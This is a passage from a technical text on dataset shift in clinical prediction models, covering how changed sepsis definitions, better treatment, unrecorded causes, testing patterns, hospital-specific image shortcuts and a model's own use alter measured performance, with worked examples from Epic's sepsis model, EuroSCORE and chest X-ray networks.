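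*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a less strict assumption for such cases, that each outcome consists of several unlabelled subclasses and only their frequencies change. In the epidemic example, mild and severe disease could then change in prevalence separately, while the symptoms of each stayed the same. The method estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled data, so it can work only if the features distinguish mild cases from severe ones. It also cannot account for a form of the disease that was absent from the development data.

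## Changes in how the outcome is defined

Corrections for a new patient mix or prevalence assume that the definition of the outcome has not changed, but it can. For example, no instrument measures sepsis directly, so hospitals identify cases by applying a rule to patients' records, and different rules select different patients.

### The outcome as the result of a rule

Let Z stand for everything about a patient's condition and record that a definition could refer to, such as blood results, vital signs, cultures, drugs given and the codes on the bill. A definition is a rule r, with r(Z) = 1 for patients who count as cases and r(Z) = 0 for everyone else, and the recorded outcome is Y = r(Z). Among patients with features x, the risk of the outcome is then

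P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ r(z) P(z | x)

where the sum runs over every possible condition and record z.

Suppose that of 100 patients who look alike on admission, 30 go on to have a blood culture, a course of antibiotics and a failing organ. Under a rule that requires all three, the risk is 30%. If a new rule also requires at least four days of antibiotics, which only 18 of the 30 received, the risk falls to 18%. The patients and their care are the same, so P(z|x) has not changed.

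A better treatment could also reduce the risk from 30% to 18%, but that would be concept shift, because P(z|x) would change while the rule stayed the same. Telling the two apart requires applying both rules to the same records, which works only if the records contain everything the rules refer to.

The same definition can also produce different outcomes when hospitals keep their records differently. If a definition requires a blood culture, a hospital that takes fewer cultures will record fewer cases among equally ill patients. Lasko and colleagues treat the disease itself as unobserved and note that a hospital's records of it depend on practice patterns, instruments, staff and financial incentives. Agreeing on a definition therefore removes only part of the difference between two hospitals' outcomes.

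Neither reweighting nor prevalence correction can account for a change in the outcome definition. Reweighting has no effect because the patient mix is the same, so every weight is 1 and the reweighted certificate still refers to the old outcome. Prevalence correction, which adjusts the odds, would be roughly right for a rare outcome if the new definition dropped cases at random, but a stricter definition is more likely to drop milder or less certain cases, whose features differ from those of the cases it keeps.

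### One model scored under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, came close to a controlled experiment by evaluating the same scores from 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis. The scores came from version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which the Mass General Brigham health system had trained on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. The model scored adult patients at the system's nine hospitals between March and August 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not influence treatment.

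Sepsis-3, a consensus definition from 2016, requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Most research uses it, and Mass General Brigham had trained the model on it. SEP-1, which US hospitals must use for quality reporting, requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of systemic inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for public-health surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

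The table includes the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average PPV as one lowers the alarm threshold to catch more cases. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC equal to the incidence, so AUPRC values are hard to compare between outcomes with different incidences.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
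| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC divided by incidence | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, patients admitted after an operation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Median time from arrival to onset of sepsis | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

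The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although it had been trained on Sepsis-3. A changed definition can therefore improve a model's measured performance as well as reduce it. If a model gives its highest scores to the most severe cases, a rule that leaves out mild cases will raise the AUROC. SEP-1 cases seem to have been the most severe, since 21.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 18.7% under ASE and a smaller share under Sepsis-3. The inflammatory signs in SEP-1 also resemble the vital signs and blood results the model uses as features. ASE depends partly on how long antibiotics will continue, which nobody knows at the time of prediction.

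AUPRC gives a different order, with Sepsis-3 first, largely because Sepsis-3 cases are the most common. Dividing each AUPRC by the incidence restores the AUROC order. Dutta and colleagues say performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of AUPRC and PPV but not of AUROC. A hospital worried about false alarms would probably agree with them, but the higher PPV comes mainly from counting more patients as septic.

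Among the 9,704 encounters for patients admitted after an operation, 210 met the Sepsis-3 definition and 199 met the ASE definition, yet the AUROC was 0.84 under one definition and 0.60 under the other. Incidence was too similar to explain this difference. Different patients must have met the two definitions, or the same patients must have met them at different times.

Timing is the main weakness of the comparison. For each definition, Dutta and colleagues used a septic patient's highest score before onset under that definition, and a later onset gives the model more time to reach a high score. The definitions rank in the same order by AUROC as by median time to onset, so part of the advantage of SEP-1 may come from when it dates onset rather than from which patients it includes. A hospital that adopts a definition has to accept both, but the study cannot show how much each contributes.

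Changing the outcome definition also worsens calibration. Predicted risks that are right on average for Sepsis-3 are about 2.5 times too high for SEP-1, because 2.9% of encounters meet the Sepsis-3 definition and only 1.2% meet the SEP-1 definition.

### Epic's first model at Michigan

The best-known dispute over an outcome definition concerns version 1 of the same model. Epic built it from 405,000 encounters at three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

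Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the septic patients, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its PPV was 12%. Of the 843 septic patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Michigan counted a stay as septic if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Singh said the two sides defined the onset and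 timing of sepsis differently. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. MedCity News (2021) quoted a blunter version, that Epic had essentially trained the model to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis".

Epic disputed the result on other grounds. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it objected that Michigan had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. It could not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Tuning could not have helped much either if it meant choosing thresholds, since Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as a regression with fixed coefficients.

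### Why Michigan's figure was lower than Epic's

Besides the changed definition, Wong, Currey and colleagues mention the use of antibiotics as a predictor and limited generalizability as possible causes of the gap in AUROC, which is between 0.13 and 0.20. Their four-system study has the same lead author as the Michigan validation.

Later evaluations of Epic's models show how large each effect can be, because each varied one thing and kept most others fixed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) again used data from Michigan, covering 77,582 hospital stays, and changed only the point after which a septic patient's scores no longer counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals twice,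 once with a single score for each stay and once with scores from every hour of the stay.

| Evaluation | Model version | What varied | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | definition of sepsis | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | cut-off time for scores | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | health system | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | one score per stay or many | 0.62 to 0.86 |

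The definition of sepsis had the smallest effect of the four. But that comparison covers only clinical definitions, and billing codes are a much looser substitute for them. The systematic review *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* found 38 published definitions based on such codes. Their sensitivity ranged from 5.9% to 82.3%, and their PPV from 5.6% to 100%, with a median of 50%. Replacing billing codes with clinical criteria could therefore change the outcome label for far more patients than replacing one set of clinical criteria with another. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation of version 1 that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That result fits Singh's explanation, but it comes from different patients.

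The strongest evidence against relying on the definition alone is how widely version 1's results varied in the four-system study. All four systems used Sepsis-3, a definition Epic had not used to train version 1, yet the best result was slightly above Epic's own range. Differences between hospitals can therefore produce a gap as large as the one at Michigan even when the hospitals use the same written definition.

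Other data also suggest that Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 patients or encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65, with extreme variation between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

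The role of antibiotics is harder to separate from the definition, because treatment orders are among the model's features and Epic also used them to date the onset of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 when they used all scores up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores made after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. These signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and in 85% of the septic stays they came before the patient met the criteria.

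Some of the fall to 0.47 would have happened with any model, because predicting sepsis earlier means working with less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no treatment orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so perhaps 0.06 of Epic's loss came from its reliance on what clinicians had already done. Epic's model probably relied on more than antibiotics, since its AUROC was 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids but 0.49 before the first order for a culture or lactate test.

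These results also complicate Singh's point about onset. Clinicians usually acted before the criteria were met, so dating onset to their intervention should have made sepsis harder to predict. If Epic had counted only scores from before the intervention, the model's AUROC at a hospital like Michigan's would have been near 0.5. The reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 must therefore reflect scores from after the intervention, easier cases selected by the billing codes, hospitals where sepsis was easier to predict, or some combination of these.

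The scoring method could add to any of these. Tuttle and colleagues tested one model on the same patients with the same outcome definition, and its AUROC was 0.86 with one score per stay but 0.62 with hourly predictions. The Michigan AUROC of 0.63 already used one score per stay, so the scoring method does not explain why it was low. However, two AUROCs for a sepsis model cannot be compared without knowing how each study chose its scores.

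The changed definition probably contributed to the gap, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how much. Evaluating version 1 on the Michigan patients under both Epic's definition and Michigan's, with the same cut-off time for scores, would test this directly. The better results of version 2 do not isolate the effect of the definition, because Epic changed the algorithm, the training definition and the scope for local tuning at the same time.

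### How far a new definition can change the error

The effect of a new definition on the error rate has a simple limit. Take a fixed set of yes-or-no predictions and two rules, r and r′, applied to the same patients. Where the rules agree about a patient, the prediction is right under both or wrong under both. Where they disagree, it is right under exactly one. Only the patients on whom the rules disagree can therefore change the error rate, and

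|error under r′ − error under r| ≤ share of patients with r′(Z) ≠ r(Z)

The bound holds for any model, and calculating the right-hand side doesn't require running the model. A hospital with a certificate under one definition can add the disagreement to get a certificate under another. If it estimates the disagreement from a sample of records, it also has to allow for sampling error. The two sides are equal when all the predictions for the disputed patients match the same rule.

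Published incidences alone give a range for the disagreement. If a share p of patients meets one definition, a share q meets the other and a share b meets both, then

disagreement = p + q − 2b

Sepsis-3 applies to 2.9% of encounters and SEP-1 to 1.2%. If every SEP-1 case is also a Sepsis-3 case, the definitions disagree on 1.7% of encounters. If no encounter meets both, they disagree on 4.1%. So switching from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 can change the error rate of any fixed set of predictions by at most 4.1 percentage points.

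However, the disputed patients can outnumber the cases. At a threshold of 9, Dutta and colleagues' model flagged 21.2% of encounters, with a sensitivity of 82.4% and a PPV of 11.4% under Sepsis-3. Per 10,000 encounters, this means 2,120 alarms and 294 cases, of which the model detected 242 and missed 52. It misclassified about 19.3% of encounters, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms.

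The same 2,120 alarms can instead be judged by SEP-1, which has 119 cases per 10,000 encounters. The incidences do not show how many of the 119 are among the flagged patients.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1, all cases flagged | SEP-1, no cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 100% | 0% |
| PPV | 11.4% | 5.6% | 0% |

The error rate changes by no more than 3.1 points, but sensitivity could be anything from 0% to 100%. PPV falls by at least half because there are too few SEP-1 cases to account for more of the alarms. If every SEP-1 case were also a Sepsis-3 case, the model could have missed at most 52 of the 119 SEP-1 cases, so sensitivity would be at least 56%.

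Changing the outcome definition can affect sensitivity and PPV much more than the error rate, because the error rate is a share of all patients, while sensitivity and PPV are shares of much smaller groups. If the disagreement is the share of patients whom the two definitions label differently, PPV can change by at most the disagreement divided by the share of patients flagged, and sensitivity by at most the disagreement divided by the larger of the two incidences. With a disagreement of 1.7% and an incidence of 2.9%, sensitivity can change by up to 59 points. With a disagreement of 4.1%, the formula no longer limits the change in sensitivity.

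In this case the AUROC of 0.94 under SEP-1 suggests that sensitivity was high. Dutta and colleagues had to score the model under SEP-1 to learn this, because they could not have inferred it from the Sepsis-3 results and the two incidences.

(The calculation assumes one fixed prediction per encounter. Dutta and colleagues let each definition's onset determine which scores counted, so some encounters could be flagged under one definition and not under another, and the bound would have to allow for those as well.)

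### Scoring a model under several definitions

Developers can evaluate a model under every plausible definition before a hospital uses it, as long as the records contain the cultures, drugs, laboratory results and codes that the definitions require. Certifying several definitions at once needs the same correction as choosing among several models, but this widens the margin only slightly. With 198,494 independent encounters and 95% confidence, the margin for the error rate grows from 0.27 percentage points for one definition to 0.32 for three and 0.44 for a hundred.

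Certifying sensitivity requires more data because sensitivity is estimated only from the cases. With 2,366 SEP-1 cases, the margin for three definitions is about 2.9 points, which is still small enough to detect most of the changes that the disagreement bound does not rule out. A hospital could switch between the listed definitions, even after seeing the results, and have a valid certificate for whichever it chose in the same population.

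The work consists of writing the rules as database queries and checking them. Dutta and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 35 patient records to confirm that their queries and definitions worked as intended. Even then, a computable definition can differ from the official one, as their version of SEP-1 did from the quality measure.

Developers cannot test a model under a definition that has not been written yet. When Epic changed its definition of sepsis for version 2 of its model, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". If so, Epic could not have used it during development. But Sepsis-3 dates from 2016 and Epic released version 1 in 2018, so Epic had time to score the finished model under the new definition before hospitals bought it.

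Definitions continue to change. Dutta and colleagues note that a revision of ASE is under consideration, and developers could evaluate their models under the draft now. For a definition with no draft, they would have to make assumptions about its content. If they assume only that at most 3% of encounters will meet it, it would disagree with Sepsis-3 on at most 5.9% of encounters, so the error rate could rise from 19.3% to at most 25.2%. Sensitivity could still fall to zero, because the model might flag none of the patients who meet the new definition.

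## Changes in how features relate to the outcome

In concept shift, patients with the same recorded features have a different risk, although the outcome is defined as before. This can have several causes. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that a changed causal mechanism, a change in an unrecorded cause and a change in how patients enter the data can all look the same statistically, but each needs a different remedy.

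### Better treatment

EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives similar figures by age for 2002 to 2016. Each cell in the table shows the values at the start and end of the period.

| Patients | Observed mortality | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths / expected deaths |
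|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 4.1% → 2.8% | 5.6% → 7.6% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
| Aged 70 to 79 | 5.1% → 3.0% | 7.9% → 10.6% | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| Aged 80 or over | 8.9% → 4.4% | 14.2% → 15.0% | 0.63 → 0.29 |

The rise in predicted risk from 5.6% to 7.6% means that surgeons were operating on patients with more recorded risk factors. If the risk of death for a given set of features had stayed the same, mortality would have risen from 4.1% to about 5.6%. Instead it fell to about 2.8%. Reweighting the early patients to match the later ones would therefore have wrongly predicted a rise in mortality over the decade.

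The likely cause is better care. Van Calster and colleagues mention improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on riskier patients. If so, these improvements changed both P(Y|X) and P(X), with opposite effects on mortality.

Prevalence correction would have lowered the predictions, but not enough. Suppose someone had first scaled EuroSCORE to fit the 2001 patients. Correcting for the fall in mortality from 4.1% to 2.8% multiplies every patient's odds by 0.67, which lowers the average prediction at the end of the period from 5.6% to nearly 4%, still well above 2.8%. If P(X|Y) had stayed the same, patients would have had fewer risk factors as mortality fell, but they had more. Estimating the new mortality from the model's own predictions would have been even worse, because those predictions rose.

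Recent outcomes would have allowed a better repair, because a hospital can use them to choose the correction factor that makes the average predicted risk match the observed mortality. EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so this would probably have removed most of the error. Some would have remained because the effects of different risk factors changed by different amounts. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the effect of an urgent operation was fairly stable, while poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the original model assigned them. They concluded that such models need to be refitted periodically or updated continuously.

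EuroSCORE II replaced the original model in 2012, mainly because of this drift. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) showed that the new model also overestimated risk, in 103,404 operations in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods. The mix of patients changed considerably, with planned operations falling from 75% to 54% of the total, but this did not substantially affect the model's performance.

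At a Latin American heart centre 2,600 metres above sea level, the model instead underestimated deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that 117 of 1,486 patients (7.9%) died between January 2019 and February 2026, against a predicted 3.1%. A correction based on Dutch patients would have made the predictions there worse. The older additive EuroSCORE came closer, with 1.5 deaths for every one predicted, perhaps because its tendency to overestimate risk elsewhere partly offset the centre's higher mortality.

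### Unrecorded causes

P(Y|X) can also change when nothing about the disease or its treatment does. Let U be a cause of the outcome that the hospital does not record. The risk for patients with recorded features x is an average over its possible values u:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, u) P(u | x)

If U becomes more common among patients with features x, the risk given x alone changes even though the risk given both x and u stays the same.

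In the earlier example, 2% of patients under 65 die and 10% of older patients do. Suppose the 10% is an average over frail patients, of whom 30% die, and the rest, of whom 5% die. The new hospital has the same share of patients over 65, but twice as many of them are frail.

| Group | Risk of death | Share of development patients | Share at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2% | 70% | 70% |
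| Over 65, not frail | 5% | 24% | 18% |
| Over 65, frail | 30% | 6% | 12% |

If both hospitals record frailty, this is a covariate shift, because the risk in each row is the same at both hospitals and only the shares differ. Weighting the three groups in the development data by 1, 0.75 and 2 gives the correct mortality of 5.9%.

If neither hospital records frailty, the same change is a pure concept shift. The two hospitals have the same age mix, so every weight is 1 and reweighting gives the old mortality of 4.4%. But the risk for patients over 65 has risen from 10% to 15%, and the recorded features can't be used to detect this. Butler and colleagues call such a change a confounder shift when the unrecorded cause affects both the features and the outcome.

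Prevalence correction helps only partly here. A hospital that knows its mortality has risen to 5.9% would multiply every patient's predicted odds by 1.36. Predictions would rise to about 13% for older patients, whose true risk is 15%, and to 2.7% for younger ones, whose risk has not changed.

To repair the model by reweighting, the new hospital would have to record frailty but would not need to record outcomes. The development data would need both. Recording more features can thus extend the guarantees for covariate shift to some concept shifts, but only if the unrecorded cause already varied among the development patients. Recording the surgical technique would not have helped EuroSCORE. There would have been no overlap, because no patient in the development data could have had an operation that surgeons had not yet invented.

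### Decisions about what to measure and when

Adding a feature can also create a concept shift. Suppose the development hospital and a new hospital have the same mix of patients, including the same share of frail ones, and a model based on age alone performs equally well at both. The developers then add a feature for whether a doctor ordered a lactate test, which helps to detect severe illness. At the development hospital, doctors order the test for the frail patients and nobody else, so 30% of tested patients die. At the new hospital, a protocol requires the test for everyone over 65. The model now predicts a 30% risk for all of them, but only 10% die.

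Reweighting would make this error look like a real difference in the patients. Tested patients rise from 6% to 30% of the total, so each tested development patient gets a weight of 5, and the estimated mortality is 10.4%, while the true figure is still 4.4%. The new hospital's features show that doctors order more tests, but not that being tested now indicates a different risk of death. Detecting that change requires either outcomes or knowledge of why doctors order the test.

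*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) formally describes this kind of change. It distinguishes the values a hospital could have observed in a patient, X, from those it did observe, X*. Two other variables record which tests the staff ordered and how much time passed between observations. In a clinical presence shift, only the distribution of this pair changes. P(X) stays the same, and so does the risk given both X and the pair. But P(X*) and P(Y|X*) change, so a model built on the recorded values is subject to both covariate shift and concept shift.

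Jeanselme and colleagues tested the idea on 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict later survival. Patients admitted at weekends who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. The researchers trained one model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. They measured performance with the C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, and called the difference between the two models' scores the "transfer loss".

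Developers often leave the pattern of testing out of their models because they expect it to vary between hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues argue that leaving it out makes models less transportable, and propose a neural network that predicts the timing and choice of the next tests as well as survival. Their evidence is weak. The overall transfer loss was 0.011 for their network and between 0.011 and 0.020 for six alternatives, with standard deviations of about 0.01. A simpler network that used the testing pattern only as an input had the same loss of 0.011. Because the transfer loss is an absolute difference, chance alone would make it positive. Weekend patients also have worse outcomes, so testing was probably not the only difference between them and weekday patients.

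A better instrument can change P(Y|X) in a similar way. Butler and colleagues cite the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move some patients from early to late stage without any change in their health. These patients tend to be sicker than those who stay in the early group but healthier than those already in the late group, so survival improves in both stages although nobody lives longer. A model that uses stage as a feature would then overestimate the risk in each. Reweighting by stage would not help, because the meaning of each stage has changed. The hospital would have to reclassify some patients by the old method or record enough outcomes to refit the model.

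### Hospital markers used as shortcuts

A neural network for chest X-rays uses any pattern in the pixels that helps it predict the label, even if the pattern doesn't come from the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

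The table gives the AUROC of three networks on test images that played no part in training.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled images but no more than 0.805 on the images from either one. The pooled figure is high because, in nearly three quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

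A network trained to identify an image's source hospital did so for over 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the two rates gave 0.849 on the pooled images and 0.683 in Indiana.

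This is strong evidence that a shortcut can inflate internal results. The evidence that it harms performance elsewhere is weaker because the Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals were wide. In the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUROC in Indiana than either single-hospital network.

The study also does not isolate one type of shift. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so the hospital's high rate partly reflects a looser outcome definition. The Indiana images also carried markers that neither training hospital's images had, which is a failure of overlap. The clearest case of concept shift would arise if Mount Sinai swapped the portable X-ray scanners on its wards with those in its emergency department. The scanners came from different manufacturers,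 and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so after a swap the same scanner marker would indicate a different risk.

A model can learn shortcuts from a single hospital's data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78 on randomly held-out patients. The AUROC fell to 0.67 on fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, pain and similar facts. Matching on scanner and order priority as well lowered it to 0.52, which is almost chance.

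Reweighting cannot fix the chest X-ray networks, because the hospitals' images overlap too little. Prevalence correction multiplies all the odds by one number, which changes neither the AUROC nor the calibration slope. The slopes between hospitals ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, so this correction would not have fixed calibration either. A new hospital would have to supply labelled images, preferably with a note of which scanner each department uses.

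The developers could have seen a warning without any outside data by calculating the AUROC within each training hospital. Those figures, 0.733 and 0.805, are a much better guide to performance elsewhere than 0.931. But this check works only for recorded markers. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference between Mount Sinai's scanners afterward, by looking through the images.

Some shortcuts would go undetected no matter how many hospitals were used for validation. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and it would do well wherever doctors treat patients before taking the X-ray. It could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients do not have the tube yet.

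Lasko and colleagues expect that removing all unstable patterns, including traces of hospital routine, could have a disastrous effect on performance, because such patterns are so common in clinical data. They note that radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why, and they see no reason a model should not use such information if it can infer it.

### Effects of the model's own use

A model that works as intended changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that patients with certain features have a 30% risk of dying and that the model raises an alert for any risk above 20%. Doctors act on 80% of the alerts, and the treatment they give halves the risk. Mortality among these patients then falls to

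30% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 18%

Someone who validates the model on the new data will find that it predicts 30% mortality where 18% of patients die, and may conclude that it overestimates risk. If the developers retrain it on these data, it will predict 18% and raise no alert. Doctors will then stop giving the extra treatment, and mortality will return to 30%.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this process with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how effective the treatment was and how often doctors followed the model. After one round of use and retraining, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of specificity, with sensitivity held at 90%. A mortality model created after a model for acute kidney injury had come into use lost 8% to 15%. When both models were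 in use at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These figures are simulated, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how effective a model's recommendations will be or how often doctors will follow them. The problem may also affect a real system in Scotland, where general practitioners can already see a score for their patients' risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the score's successor, notes that doctors may have intervened because of the existing score and so altered the data used to build the new one.

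Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, more of those patients will die, and the model will seem to rank patients better than before. A stable or rising AUROC after deployment is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe.

A less direct effect, described by Van Calster and colleagues, is that staff may measure a model's features more carefully once it is in use. This can make the model's predictions less valid if it was built on poorer measurements.

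Reweighting by the model's features has no effect on the example above, because the patients' features have not changed. Prevalence correction would lower the predictions to match the lower mortality, which repeats the mistake of retraining. The hospital needs to know which predictions its doctors saw and what they did in response. Vaid and colleagues suggest that recording model use may be necessary for prediction to remain viable. A hospital could also hide the predictions for a random group of patients to measure the risk without alerts, but that group would lose any benefit from them.

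### The pneumonia model and asthma

In a well-known example of a misleading clinical model, researchers in 1997 modeled the risk of death among patients hospitalized with pneumonia. Lasko and colleagues recount that a 2015 study of an interpretable learning method found that patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a doctor who used the model to decide whom to treat at home might have sent home some of the patients in the greatest danger.

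Lasko and colleagues argue that the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care. Its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. The 1997 researchers had stated openly that they were assuming the two likelihoods would be similar for low-risk patients, but this was false for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues reject the usual explanations, which blame machine learning or the data. Some later writers had described the error as an unintended consequence of a model learning subtle patterns without the vital context, and others thought the data distribution was distorted.

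The formula for unrecorded causes connects the two accounts if U is now the treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care and 30% die when treated at home. Nearly all of them receive intensive care in the development data, so the model predicts a risk of about 5%. If another hospital treats such patients the same way, there is no shift, the prediction is right there too, and the model would pass an external validation. P(Y|X) changes only when a hospital begins to send these patients home because of the model's prediction. Data from before and after that decision would show a concept shift caused by the hospital's use of the model.

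Lasko and colleagues therefore have the better explanation, at least for anyone deciding whether to use the model. A hospital watching for dataset shift would see nothing wrong until patients began to die, but it could have found the problem earlier by asking which treatment the predictions assumed.

Neither reweighting nor prevalence correction would have helped. Reweighting works only if the development data include patients who resemble future patients in both features and treatment, and a dataset of hospital patients contains nobody who was treated at home. Prevalence correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so patients with asthma would still have ranked among the safest. A randomised trial could provide the missing outcomes of comparable patients treated at home, but only for patients whom doctors were willing to send home, and few doctors would include patients with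 asthma.

In 2015, the researchers instead changed the weights for asthma and any other features that seemed counterintuitive by hand. This removes a dangerous prediction when someone recognises it as implausible. The unchanged weights still reflect the risk of death with hospital treatment.

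## How often each type of shift accounts for failures

Individual cases show that each type of shift can make a clinical model fail, but not which type does so most often. Two benchmarks from 2023 measured shift across many datasets, and their results seem to conflict. In one, losses of accuracy were linked to changes in how common the outcome is, while in the other, most large losses were attributed to changes in P(Y|X).

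### TableShift

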